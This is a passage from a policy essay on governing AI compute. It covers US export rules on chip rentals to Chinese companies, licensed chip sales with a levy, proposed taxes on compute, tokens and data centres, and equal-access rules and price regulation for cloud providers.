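| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Running 758 H100s would take about one megawatt before cooling, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure for server power. That is roughly a thousandth of the electricity used for computing at the largest American sites. The chips would cost about $24 million at the price Scher and colleagues give.

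At 40 per cent utilisation, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so nobody will train a frontier model on them. They could finish a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, in 115 days. A Chinese developer could therefore rent enough capacity for such a run without a licence, provided the data centre had no other restricted customers.

It might also rent 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. It would then have 7,570 chips for experiments or for serving users, and each provider would see only a tenth of the total. Using them all for one training run would be harder, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly, which would be slow and might make them "linked".

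### Whether BIS has the power

BIS claims that part of the new control was already law. A 2023 rule required a licence to send chips abroad for a company headquartered in China, and BIS now says that this always covered foreign data centres where a Chinese company bought the capacity or remotely used more than 50 per cent of it. Providers who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 have reason to object, and Morrison Foerster call the claims about past deployments "contestable". In May 2026 BIS had told data centres holding chips without the required licence that they could keep using them until further notice, so its enforcement had been mild up to then.

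BIS's power to license a rental service is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, and WilmerHale infer from this that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. Hoover's radio restrictions failed in the *Zenith* case because Congress hadn't authorised them, and a data centre that BIS penalised could try the same defence.

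Few companies are likely to risk defying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to test its authority in court. Zenith already owned its transmitter when it defied the Commerce Department over its radio licence, whereas a data centre needs new chips every few years. BIS can put a company on the Entity List, which would cut it off from American suppliers long before a court ruled.

### Licensed sales to China, with a levy

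The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was approving chip sales while it prepared to restrict rentals. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

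The conditions in the Federal Register protect American buyers as well as national security. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped for use in the United States, and production for China must not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must also check its own customers to keep prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely.

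Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If all 880,000 were H200s, they would add more than 40 per cent to the Chinese compute implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. But none had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

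Trump's terms included a share of the revenue for the government, so the licence came with a levy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget limits the fees it collects, but a share of sales grows with every chip BIS approves, which gives the government an incentive to grant licences. Fosdick and Scott worried about a similar incentive in state liquor shops.

The levy is also legally vulnerable because the American Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government would have to show that a payment tied to an export licence is not an export tax, or collect it at another point. Either way, the levy raises no money while no chips ship.

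### The suspension of June 2026

Export controls can also stop a company from supplying a model. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of American export restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to the company's account in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

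The government interrupted two models for nearly three weeks, although Congress had not passed a law for licensing models. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company could read the conditions in advance and appeal if it lost its licence. Export controls offer much less protection, since Congress exempted most decisions under them from court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. This lets officials act quickly, which would be valuable in a real emergency. But officials could also use the controls to pressure a developer for other reasons, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the emergency was real.

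Anthropic later circulated a draft bill that would restrict such powers. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No other department could suspend a model. Anthropic would benefit from these limits. A judge would at least make the government state its reasons, though an official with good but incomplete evidence might not meet this standard in time.

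The November rule gives BIS similar discretion over hardware. Officials can require an individual company to get a licence by telling it that particular chips pose an unacceptable risk of reaching a restricted data centre, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Which providers gain

American cloud companies gain most in the five new licence countries. Amazon or Microsoft can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence if the exporter files a monthly report, while a Malaysian competitor must wait for a licence. The exemption also applies when the end user is American, so some local firms may build data centres for American tenants instead of competing with them.

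Data centres inside the United States have an advantage because the new control covers only chips that leave the country or change hands abroad. It doesn't apply to a Chinese company renting from a site in Virginia. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed customer checks for American clouds that would have covered such rentals, but the checks never came into force. It is odd to control a rental in Malaysia more tightly than the same rental in the United States, although American officials can investigate a provider in Virginia far more easily.

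Other advantages depend on diplomacy. BIS presumes that it will approve most chip transfers to the United Arab Emirates, and some companies there need no licence, while Israel gets less favourable treatment. The rule also tightens controls on chips that foreign factories make for outside designers, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS hasn't already approved.

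Complying takes lawyers, software and staff. Katten advises data centres to screen their customers' owners, track the compute each group of companies uses across all linked sites, and write audit and termination rights into contracts. It also advises lenders to check compliance, so a small provider may have to satisfy its bank as well as its chip supplier. Much of this work costs about the same for 1,000 chips as for 100,000.

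Penalties give suppliers a strong reason to be cautious. A civil fine can reach about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to a legal advisory on Mondaq. On a $24 million order of 758 H100s, the maximum would be about $48 million. The supplier also bears the risk when a data centre won't identify its customers. Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to well-known buyers, so it has little reason to risk selling to a small reseller. Suppliers' refusals to sell could keep more firms out of the market than BIS does, and a firm can't appeal when a supplier prefers another customer.

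### Does it keep compute from China?

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step towards keeping chips out of the wrong hands. The rule should make large rentals much harder, because a Chinese developer now needs a provider willing either to apply for a licence or to break the rule, and the providers most worth renting from have the most to lose by breaking it.

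It will do less about companies that already ignore the law. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that smuggling was widespread even when companies could rent chips legally. With less to rent, demand for smuggled chips may rise. The licence requirement for the five countries is a response to that risk, and on 23 November Commerce added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. One of them, the data-centre company Megaspeed, had faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Import figures can't establish how common smuggling is, because a chip in Malaysia may be serving local users, serving a Chinese customer lawfully or being held for smuggling.

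The rule also fits awkwardly with the approved sales. Alibaba's 75,000 chips would be about 100 times the number of H100s that a data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Renting is usually more secure than selling, because the provider can still disconnect the customer. Once a chip is in a Chinese company's building, American officials have to trust the buyer or find a way to inspect. The administration wants to sell partly for commercial reasons, to keep American chips' dominant share of the world market. If Chinese companies can neither buy nor rent American chips, they have more reason to develop their own.

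A company's headquarters are easier to establish than its intentions, and few applicants can change them. But nationality is a poor measure of danger. The control covers a Chinese hospital that wants 800 chips to study proteins, but not a reckless developer from a friendly country that wants 80,000. It may slow China's military use of AI, as BIS intends, without making anyone else's AI safer.

### Bills in Congress

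BIS can change or withdraw its rules without asking Congress, as the history of the Diffusion Rule shows. Several bills would put chip controls into law:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act, in its latest version, would stop American companies from ever selling China the most advanced chips, and would also outlaw Chinese use of them over a network.
- The Chip Security Act would tell BIS to require a way of tracking the location of exported chips.
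- The MATCH Act would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, by extending those controls to their companies if they don't.

All three had strong support in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the Senate included versions of them in its annual defence bill. At the start of December 2026, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the bill's final text. A permanent ban would end BIS's discretion to approve sales and any revenue from those sales.

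The tracking requirement would address smuggling more directly than customer checks do, because a seller could find out that a chip had left the data centre it was sold to. A location check wouldn't reveal who was renting the chip, however. Nvidia has already said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are.

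## Taxes on AI compute

A compute tax leaves the market open to anyone who can pay, without requiring officials to decide which companies deserve to enter. By December 2026, several American senators wanted to tax data centres, mostly to raise money for workers and communities. Economists disagree about whether such taxes make sense, partly because supporters want them for different reasons.

### Revenue, harm and delay

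Some supporters of taxing AI compute want revenue, because governments rely heavily on taxing wages and will need something else to tax if AI does more of the work. Others want companies to pay for the harm they cause, such as higher electricity bills near data centres. Still others want to slow AI down to give workers or safety researchers more time.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) suggest spending some of the tax revenue on AI oversight, which governments struggle to fund. They also point out that Congress can pass taxes through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A licensing law would normally need 60 votes out of 100, and the president can veto either kind of bill.

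One tax can't achieve all of these aims. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, explain that a tax high enough to slow AI sharply leaves little to tax, so it can't also raise much money. A tax on harm should match the damage, regardless of how much it raises. Relying on the revenue also gives a government a reason to want more compute, much as the levy on chip sales to China gives the US government a reason to approve them.

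### Hardware or use

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that AI could gradually erode governments' two main tax bases, wages and consumer spending. They distinguish taxes on AI hardware, which apply to chips and data centres even when idle, from taxes on its use, which apply to what the hardware produces, such as chatbot answers.

Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing hardware at present. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, a summary of their framework, they compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

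Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, bases the same objection on a well-known result by the economists Diamond and Mirrlees, that governments should tax final products and not the goods businesses use to make them. Companies use compute to discover drugs, forecast the weather and detect fraud. A compute tax will make everything produced with compute more expensive, and some companies will switch to worse methods to avoid it.

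Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when consumers buy them. Albrecht replies that this is an ordinary sales tax and shouldn't be called a compute tax. He is right, and the tax would also do little to restrain frontier training, since a developer renting chips is a business buying an input, which the tax would exempt.

Some economists do not accept that AI should be exempt from tax as an input. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that, in their model, governments should start taxing AI when office and professional workers begin to consider manual jobs. That may happen only once AI can replace people in many kinds of mental work, so it is possible to accept the model and still oppose a tax today. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of proposals, adds that taxing the kinds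 of capital that mainly benefit high earners might limit inequality.

### A tax per FLOP

A FLOP tax charges for each arithmetic operation that AI chips perform. It could cover all AI computing or only training. An auditor could estimate the number of operations from cloud providers' billing records.

Sammet and Wale designed a similar tax for a contest on ways to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. They would multiply a model's parameter count (the number of values it learns) by the amount of training data, and tax the result above a threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to this product, so the proposal is close to a FLOP tax. Further training of an existing model would also count, so developers could not avoid the tax by training in stages.

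At their example rate, the tax on a model the size of GPT-3 would have been $1 billion, about 200 times the cost of training it. A tax that high would practically be a ban, and it would raise almost nothing.

A fixed charge per FLOP also raises less tax for the same capability as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability after two years with an eighth of the operations and pay an eighth of the tax. If the tax covered only training, a developer could also reduce its bill by training a smaller model and letting it compute for longer on each question, since that counts as inference.

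### A tax per token, and how to audit it

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose that governments tax tokens at the point of sale. With a 10 per cent tax, a developer that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers by companies with revenue above a threshold.

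The cloud provider that runs the model would check what the developer reported:

1. It compares the developer's token count with its own usage records, without looking inside the model.
2. If it can't verify the count, it charges a "norm" rate, the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses for a job. Norway taxes oil on a similar principle.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors get access to the model's internal workings and count the tokens directly.

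Irwin and colleagues admit that only the last step would work today, and developers would resist that step most because it exposes their trade secrets. The simpler checks face several problems. A model can split the same sentence into tokens in more than one way, and the token count depends on the language. Many models produce hidden reasoning that the customer never sees. A developer could also secretly substitute a cheaper model.

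Token counts matter less if the tax is a percentage of the bill, as in their example, because auditors could check invoices, as sales-tax inspectors already do. Counting tokens would be essential for a fixed tax per token, or for taxing a free chatbot, which sends no bill.

This also affects their argument that a token tax is more stable than a FLOP tax. In their example, a developer learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, so its FLOP tax halves while its token tax stays the same. But if competition makes the developer cut its prices, a percentage tax on the bill falls too, so only a fixed charge per token is as stable as they claim.

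A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own chips buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding such companies through an international register of advanced chips, so their tax would eventually depend on registration. They would also accept a combination of token and FLOP taxes.

### Three charges and two developers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation:

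- chip-seconds = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^12
- chip-hours = 1.25 × 10^12 ÷ 3,600 = about 347 million
- cost at an illustrative $2 an hour = about $694 million

A smaller developer does a run a thousandth the size.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Compute bill | $694 million | $694,000 |
| 10% tax on the bill | $69.4 million | $69,400 |
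| Flat registration fee of $100,000 | $100,000 (0.014% of the bill) | $100,000 (14.4%) |
| 10% levy on compute above 10^26 FLOP | $55.6 million (8%) | Nothing |

The flat fee is trivial for the large developer but costs the small one more than the 10 per cent tax would. It takes the largest share from whoever has the least to spend. A fee of $1,000 would avoid this and could still pay for a simple register.

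The threshold levy exempts the small developer while taxing every extra chip-hour of the large run at 10 per cent. But if the threshold applied to each run separately, the large developer could train for 10^26 FLOP, stop, and continue in a "new" run. The tax authority would have to add up all the training a model had received, as Sammet and Wale propose.

None of the three charges is likely to stop the large run. A company that can spend $694 million on compute will probably pay another $69 million if it expects the model to be profitable.

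A company that uses its own chips has no rental bill to tax, so the authority would need to estimate a rental price for the chips or charge per FLOP. At these prices, a 10 per cent tax comes to about 14 cents per 10^18 FLOP.

### Pricing a disaster

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax on a harmful activity should equal the damage that one more unit of it does to other people. If a tonne of pollution does $50 of damage, the tax is $50, and a factory will emit the tonne only if doing so is worth more than $50 to the factory. Albrecht notes that, by the same rule, the government should subsidise compute if it mainly helps outsiders, for example by enabling inventions elsewhere in the economy, although he doubts that anyone could set the subsidy well.

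The tax on a possible accident should be based on its expected damage, which is the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. If the large run might cause $1 trillion of damage, for example, the expected damage is $1 trillion multiplied by the probability of the accident.

| Chance of the disaster | Expected damage, and so the tax | Share of the compute bill |
|---|---|---|
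| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 144% |

The right tax could range from negligible to almost one and a half times the cost of the run, depending on the probability that the run causes a disaster. Nobody knows how to measure that probability, and there is no record of past AI disasters to estimate it from. The tax also wouldn't cover the damage. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the government would collect $100 million per run, while a disaster would cost it $1 trillion.

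Governments could instead limit the activity. If officials knew exactly what it would cost companies to cut back, a tax and a limit could achieve the same result. In practice they have to guess. A tax set on a wrong guess leads to too much or too little of the activity, while a limit set on a wrong guess may force companies to make cuts that cost far more than they are worth. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which mistake is worse. In simplified form, his result is:

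advantage of a tax over a limit = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here σ² measures how uncertain officials are about companies' costs, c is how quickly the cost of cutting one more unit rises as the cuts deepen, and b is how quickly the damage from one more unit rises as activity grows. A tax is better than a limit if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller.

This can favour a tax even when the risk is catastrophic. If each run independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, 100 runs would have a combined chance of 0.995 per cent, almost 100 times that of a single run. Each extra run would add about the same risk as the one before, so b would be close to zero.

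But if danger rises sharply once a model passes a certain level of capability, b is large around that level. A tax that was slightly too low could let a company cross it, and a single company might be enough to create the danger. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal thinks this is closer to the truth, because the first company to build a more powerful model creates most of the new danger and companies that later build similar ones add less. Pollution taxes suit millions of drivers, but perhaps fewer than five companies could win a race to AGI, so the commenter would require those companies to get formal permission from an international body.

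That is a good argument for a limit if officials know roughly where the danger begins. A limit defined in FLOP would go out of date, just as a tax defined in FLOP would.

### The data-centre tax proposals of 2026

Senator Ron Wyden, who becomes chairman of the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, has the most detailed American plan. In August, the committee's Democratic staff proposed an excise tax on data-centre operators' gross receipts, meaning their revenue before costs, at a "low single-digit rate" (*Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, 2026). A draft bill followed in the autumn. It left the rate undecided but made it higher for data centres that the largest cloud companies use, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

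The August plan exempted small IT departments that served only their own business, and small local operators unless they sold to one of the largest cloud companies. For all but the largest companies, it exempted the share of a data centre's assets that dated from before 2024. If $1 million of a site's equipment dated from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, the tax would fall by 20 per cent.

Under the plan, the largest companies, such as Google and Meta, could not avoid the tax by using their own chips instead of renting them out. The tax would apply to a site's actual receipts or to a minimum equal to its costs plus a profit margin, whichever was greater. If costs were $1 billion a year, the margin 10 per cent and the tax 3 per cent, the owner would owe $33 million even if it rented out no chips. As possible tests, the staff suggested applying the minimum to operators with more than $25 billion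 of data-centre assets, and to any site that did more than half its work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services.

Other members of Congress have proposed different taxes:

| Sponsor | What the proposal would tax |
|---|---|
| Ruben Gallego | Data centres' gross revenue, at 10% |
| Elizabeth Warren | Data centres' energy use, with larger sites paying more |
| Andrea Salinas | Data centres' electricity |
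| Bernie Moreno | State and local incentives that large AI data centres receive, at 100% |
| Bernie Sanders | Certain AI companies' shares, with a one-time levy of 50% |

Warren set out her idea for a tax on AI data centers in a magazine article, Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Salinas's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives is the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*. Sanders would put the shares collected through his tax in a public fund that pays Americans a yearly dividend, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. His tax would change who owns AI companies but might hardly affect how much compute they use.

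A tax on gross receipts can take a share of profit much larger than its rate. An operator that keeps 10 cents of profit from each dollar of revenue and can't raise its prices would lose 30 per cent of its profit to a 3 per cent tax and all of it to Gallego's 10 per cent tax. In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that Wyden's tax could push a data centre's total taxes above its profit in some parts of the country. But while chips are in short supply, operators could probably pass much of the tax on to AI developers.

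### Limits on depreciation

Some lawmakers would instead remove tax breaks from data centres, above all bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment from its taxable income in the first year rather than over several years. Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips and pays corporate tax at 21 per cent. Deducting the full cost immediately saves it $21 million. If it spread the deduction evenly over five years, the savings would be worth only about $18.1 million today, at 8 per cent interest. Losing the tax break would have roughly the same effect as raising the price of the chips by 3 per cent.

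U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centres and make operators report their electricity and water use. According to the Tax Foundation, a tax policy research group, a building would lose the tax break if at least 20 per cent of its work were for AI, though one with a high environmental rating could keep it. A House bill from Kristen McDonald Rivet would deny the tax break to data centres above 50 megawatts.

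The Cato Institute objects that immediate deduction is not a subsidy, because companies already deduct wages in the year they pay them and bonus depreciation treats equipment the same way. Warren sees a bias towards machines, because employers pay payroll taxes on workers. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted by Albrecht, similarly says that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one with the same revenue and 1,000 machines. Congress could fix this by cutting payroll taxes, without taxing compute.

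The law firm Akin, in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), considers limits on tax breaks more likely to pass than Wyden's excise, since some Republicans support them. Mayer Brown thinks Congress could add the limits to a larger bill that has to pass, such as one on highway spending or the debt limit. Voters seem receptive, having backed limits on data centres in 52 of the 53 local measures decided by mid-November. Those votes were about building data centres nearby, rather than the risk of someone training a dangerous model inside one.

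### How much money a tax would raise

The Tax Foundation estimates that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year, compared with a federal deficit of $2 trillion in 2026. Albrecht reports that Korinek, who takes the threat to jobs seriously, has said a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money". Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital in general, including profits and investment gains. Albrecht opposes that too, because he expects it to reduce investment and leave workers with lower wages.

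ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* questions whether AI threatens tax revenue. It calculates that labour's share of national income, about 57 per cent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year for tax revenue to decline. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by about 0.1 per cent a year. This is less reassuring about a gradual decline in labour's share than about a sudden collapse. If the share fell by one point a year, revenue could keep growing, but more slowly than the economy and perhaps more slowly than the cost of supporting people without work. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that nobody can yet foresee such a future well enough to redesign the tax system for it.

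### Taxes and grid charges already in place

Virginia has enacted the first American excise tax on the electricity that data centres use, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). The state kept a sales-tax exemption for data centre equipment, which still encourages companies to build them.

Chicago taxes rented computing under a city tax on leased property. Customers pay it on what they use in the city, wherever the servers are, and it covers ordinary business software as well as AI.

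A charge for connecting to the electricity grid differs from a tax because the payer gets a service in return. In Ohio, large data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Otherwise households might have to pay for power lines that a utility built for a data centre but that it never needed. The American law on grid costs signed in December 2026 also sets a charge for a service. Such charges should cover the cost of the grid, whereas a government can set a tax at any level and spend the money on something else.

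### Moving abroad

ITIF argues that an American compute tax would send investment abroad. It says companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico because of opposition to data centres at home. Export controls would do little to stop them, since American companies can generally take chips to Brazil without a licence.

Companies can't move a finished data centre, so a tax would mainly affect where they build next. A developer can train a model thousands of miles from its customers. Wyden's tax would cover data centres in the United States. His staff left open how to treat foreign data centres that serve Americans, but suggested taxing American customers' payments to data centres in space.

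How much relocation matters depends on the aim of the tax. If a company moves its data centre from Ohio to Mexico, its former neighbours no longer have to worry about its effect on their electricity bills, but the government loses revenue. The risk from a dangerous model stays much the same, and American officials may find it harder to monitor the company.

Irwin and colleagues would avoid the problem by taxing tokens where the customer is, as Chicago does with rented computing. This should protect revenue, and it would let countries without AI companies collect some of it. The tax would do less to slow training, because a developer could train anywhere and pay only when it sold the results. Small countries might also face retaliation. The United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together.

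### Careful and careless developers

Suppose two developers each train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One tests it thoroughly and protects it from theft, while the other does neither. They would owe the same compute tax. If the careful developer had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster and the careless one a 1 in 1,000 chance, under Pigou's rule they would owe $10 million and $1 billion respectively. Taxing both $100 million would overcharge the careful developer by $90 million and undercharge the careless one by $900 million. It would also leave the careful developer with less money for safety work.

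A government could offer a discount to developers that pass a safety audit. Warner's bill similarly lets buildings with high energy-efficiency ratings keep their tax break. But an auditor can measure how much energy a building uses far more reliably than how dangerous a model is. Deciding who gets the discount would require the same difficult judgement as deciding who gets a licence, although a mistake would cost a safe developer money instead of keeping it out of the market.

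## Public computing and equal-access rules for cloud providers

Under open access, anyone may build a frontier cluster, but few companies can pay for one. 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion at the price per chip implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, excluding the building and power supply. Everyone else has to rent, often from a company that develops competing models. A government that wants a more open market can make cloud providers treat their customers equally, or it can supply compute itself.

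### The largest cloud providers

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but competition regulators have looked at cloud services more broadly, including storage and ordinary business computing.

In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published the results of a 21-month inquiry into the cloud market. Amazon and Microsoft together took up to 70 per cent of British customers' spending in the £10.5 billion market, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*. Smaller providers couldn't match the largest companies' economies of scale. Customers who wanted to switch had to pay to move their data and often lacked staff with the right skills, according to TVBEurope's *UK Competition and Markets Authority calls for increased competition in cloud market*.

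The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the regulator consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on how they treat customers. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to start that process, because both companies had offered changes voluntarily. By October both had begun connecting their data centres with rivals', starting with Google's, and had removed data-transfer fees for customers who switch, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*.

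The CMA wanted them to do more and did not rule out a formal cloud investigation. In November it asked cloud developers for further evidence, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027.

Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary promises are hard to enforce. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the CMA's approach sensible, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. The law firm Steptoe points out in *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* that cloud computing has no single monopoly supplier. That is a good reason for caution about regulating ordinary cloud services, but having several suppliers doesn't help an AI developer much if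 they have all run out of chips.

### Investors that are also suppliers

For the report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used the agency's power to demand documents from five companies and collected information up to September 2024. The table gives the publicly reported sums.

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
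|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investments total $24.3 billion, much of which would return to the investors as payment for computing. Anthropic promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested. One cloud company noted that it risked little by building for its partner, because if the partner ran out of money, it could rent the chips to others or use them itself.

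The developers got engineering help and discounts larger than some of those the cloud companies advertised. In return, the cloud companies got rights to a share of the developers' profits or revenue and, in some cases, access to their models and confidential business data. At least one developer couldn't release a model until its partner's cloud also offered it. All three cloud companies develop their own models, so they could use what they learned to compete with their partners.

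The FTC staff also worried that a cloud company might keep chips from its partner's rivals. They didn't show that any company had done so, and they made no finding of illegal conduct, but they did find evidence of a shortage. One provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs. In 2023 a provider admitted that it was turning away start-ups that needed a burst of computing but couldn't sign a long contract.

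Ferguson, joined by another commissioner, agreed with only part of the report (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). The law firm Troutman (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, as it was when the partnership began.

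These partnerships may have helped competition between model developers, even if they harmed it between cloud providers. The staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and computing for OpenAI and Anthropic. If regulators had banned such investments, Google might have faced weaker rivals.

### Separating the cloud from the models

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose regulating cloud providers somewhat like railways or telephone companies. They want rules set in advance because a rival may close before a lawsuit under competition law can help it.

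One of Narechania and Sitaraman's precedents is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying goods from companies in which they had a stake. A railway with no goods of its own has less reason to give other companies' goods worse service. A similar law for AI would stop a company from both running a cloud service and developing models. Narechania and Sitaraman like this approach partly because it's easy to enforce. An inspector needs to know only which businesses a company is in, not how it treats each customer.

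However, the railway rule would cause trouble if Congress copied it literally. Amazon and Google would have to stop hosting Anthropic or sell their shares in it. SpaceX would have to choose between training models and renting capacity to Anthropic, which would lose a supplier if SpaceX kept its models. Meta, which mostly uses its chips for its own models, could comply by renting to nobody. The rule could therefore reduce the amount of compute available to rent, even though it is meant to widen access.

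Separation also wouldn't create spare chips at a full cluster. An independent owner would have no laboratory of its own to favour, but it could still promise the whole cluster to one customer for five years.

### Equal access when the chips run out

Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore also consider a duty to serve all customers on equal terms, at published prices, either alongside separation or instead of it. Without separation, Google could keep both its cloud and its model laboratory but would have to treat the laboratory like any other customer. This rule would be harder to enforce than separation, because the regulator would have to compare prices and waiting times, and customers might be afraid to complain about a company they depend on.

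When customers ask for more chips than a provider has, the regulator would also have to decide how to share the chips. Suppose four customers ask for a total of 160,000 H100s at a cluster that has 100,000. If each gets the same fraction of its request, each gets 62.5 per cent. The times below are for a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Customer | Chips requested | Time with all of them | Chips received | Time with those |
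|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own laboratory | 80,000 | 36 days | 50,000 | 58 days |
| Large rival | 50,000 | 58 days | 31,250 | 93 days |
| Smaller rival | 20,000 | 145 days | 12,500 | 231 days |
| Start-up | 10,000 | 289 days | 6,250 | 463 days |

This treats everyone alike, but a customer that expects to get 62.5 per cent of its request will ask for more than it needs. Serving customers in order of arrival would favour those that already hold long contracts, and an auction would favour the richest developers.

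For large training runs, taking turns can work better than dividing the chips. If two developers each use half the cluster for a run of 10^26 FLOP, both finish after 58 days. If each uses the whole cluster in turn, the first finishes after 29 days and the second still finishes after 58. But this wouldn't work for a company serving a chatbot, which needs chips continuously to answer its users.

The provider could also set aside some chips for short rentals. Five per cent of this cluster would be 5,000 H100s, which could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about 17 days. This would help the start-ups in the FTC's documents more than equal prices would, because they could not rent many chips without a long commitment.

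### Setting the price

Equal access means little if the price is out of reach. A regulator could set the price itself, as regulators have done for utilities, at a level that covers the company's costs and gives it a reasonable return on its investment:

price per chip-hour = (running costs + depreciation + return on capital) ÷ chip-hours sold

Take a full cluster of 100,000 H100s that cost $3.1 billion, with assumed running costs of $200 million a year and an allowed return of 10 per cent:

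- The cluster sells 100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million chip-hours a year.
- If the chips last five years, depreciation is $620 million a year. With the $310 million return and the running costs, the owner needs $1.13 billion in the first year, or about $1.29 per chip-hour.
- If the chips last three years, depreciation is $1.03 billion, and the price is about $1.76.

The allowed price rises by more than a third if the regulator expects the chips to last three years instead of five. A chip's useful life is hard to predict, and a company would have good reason to argue for three years.

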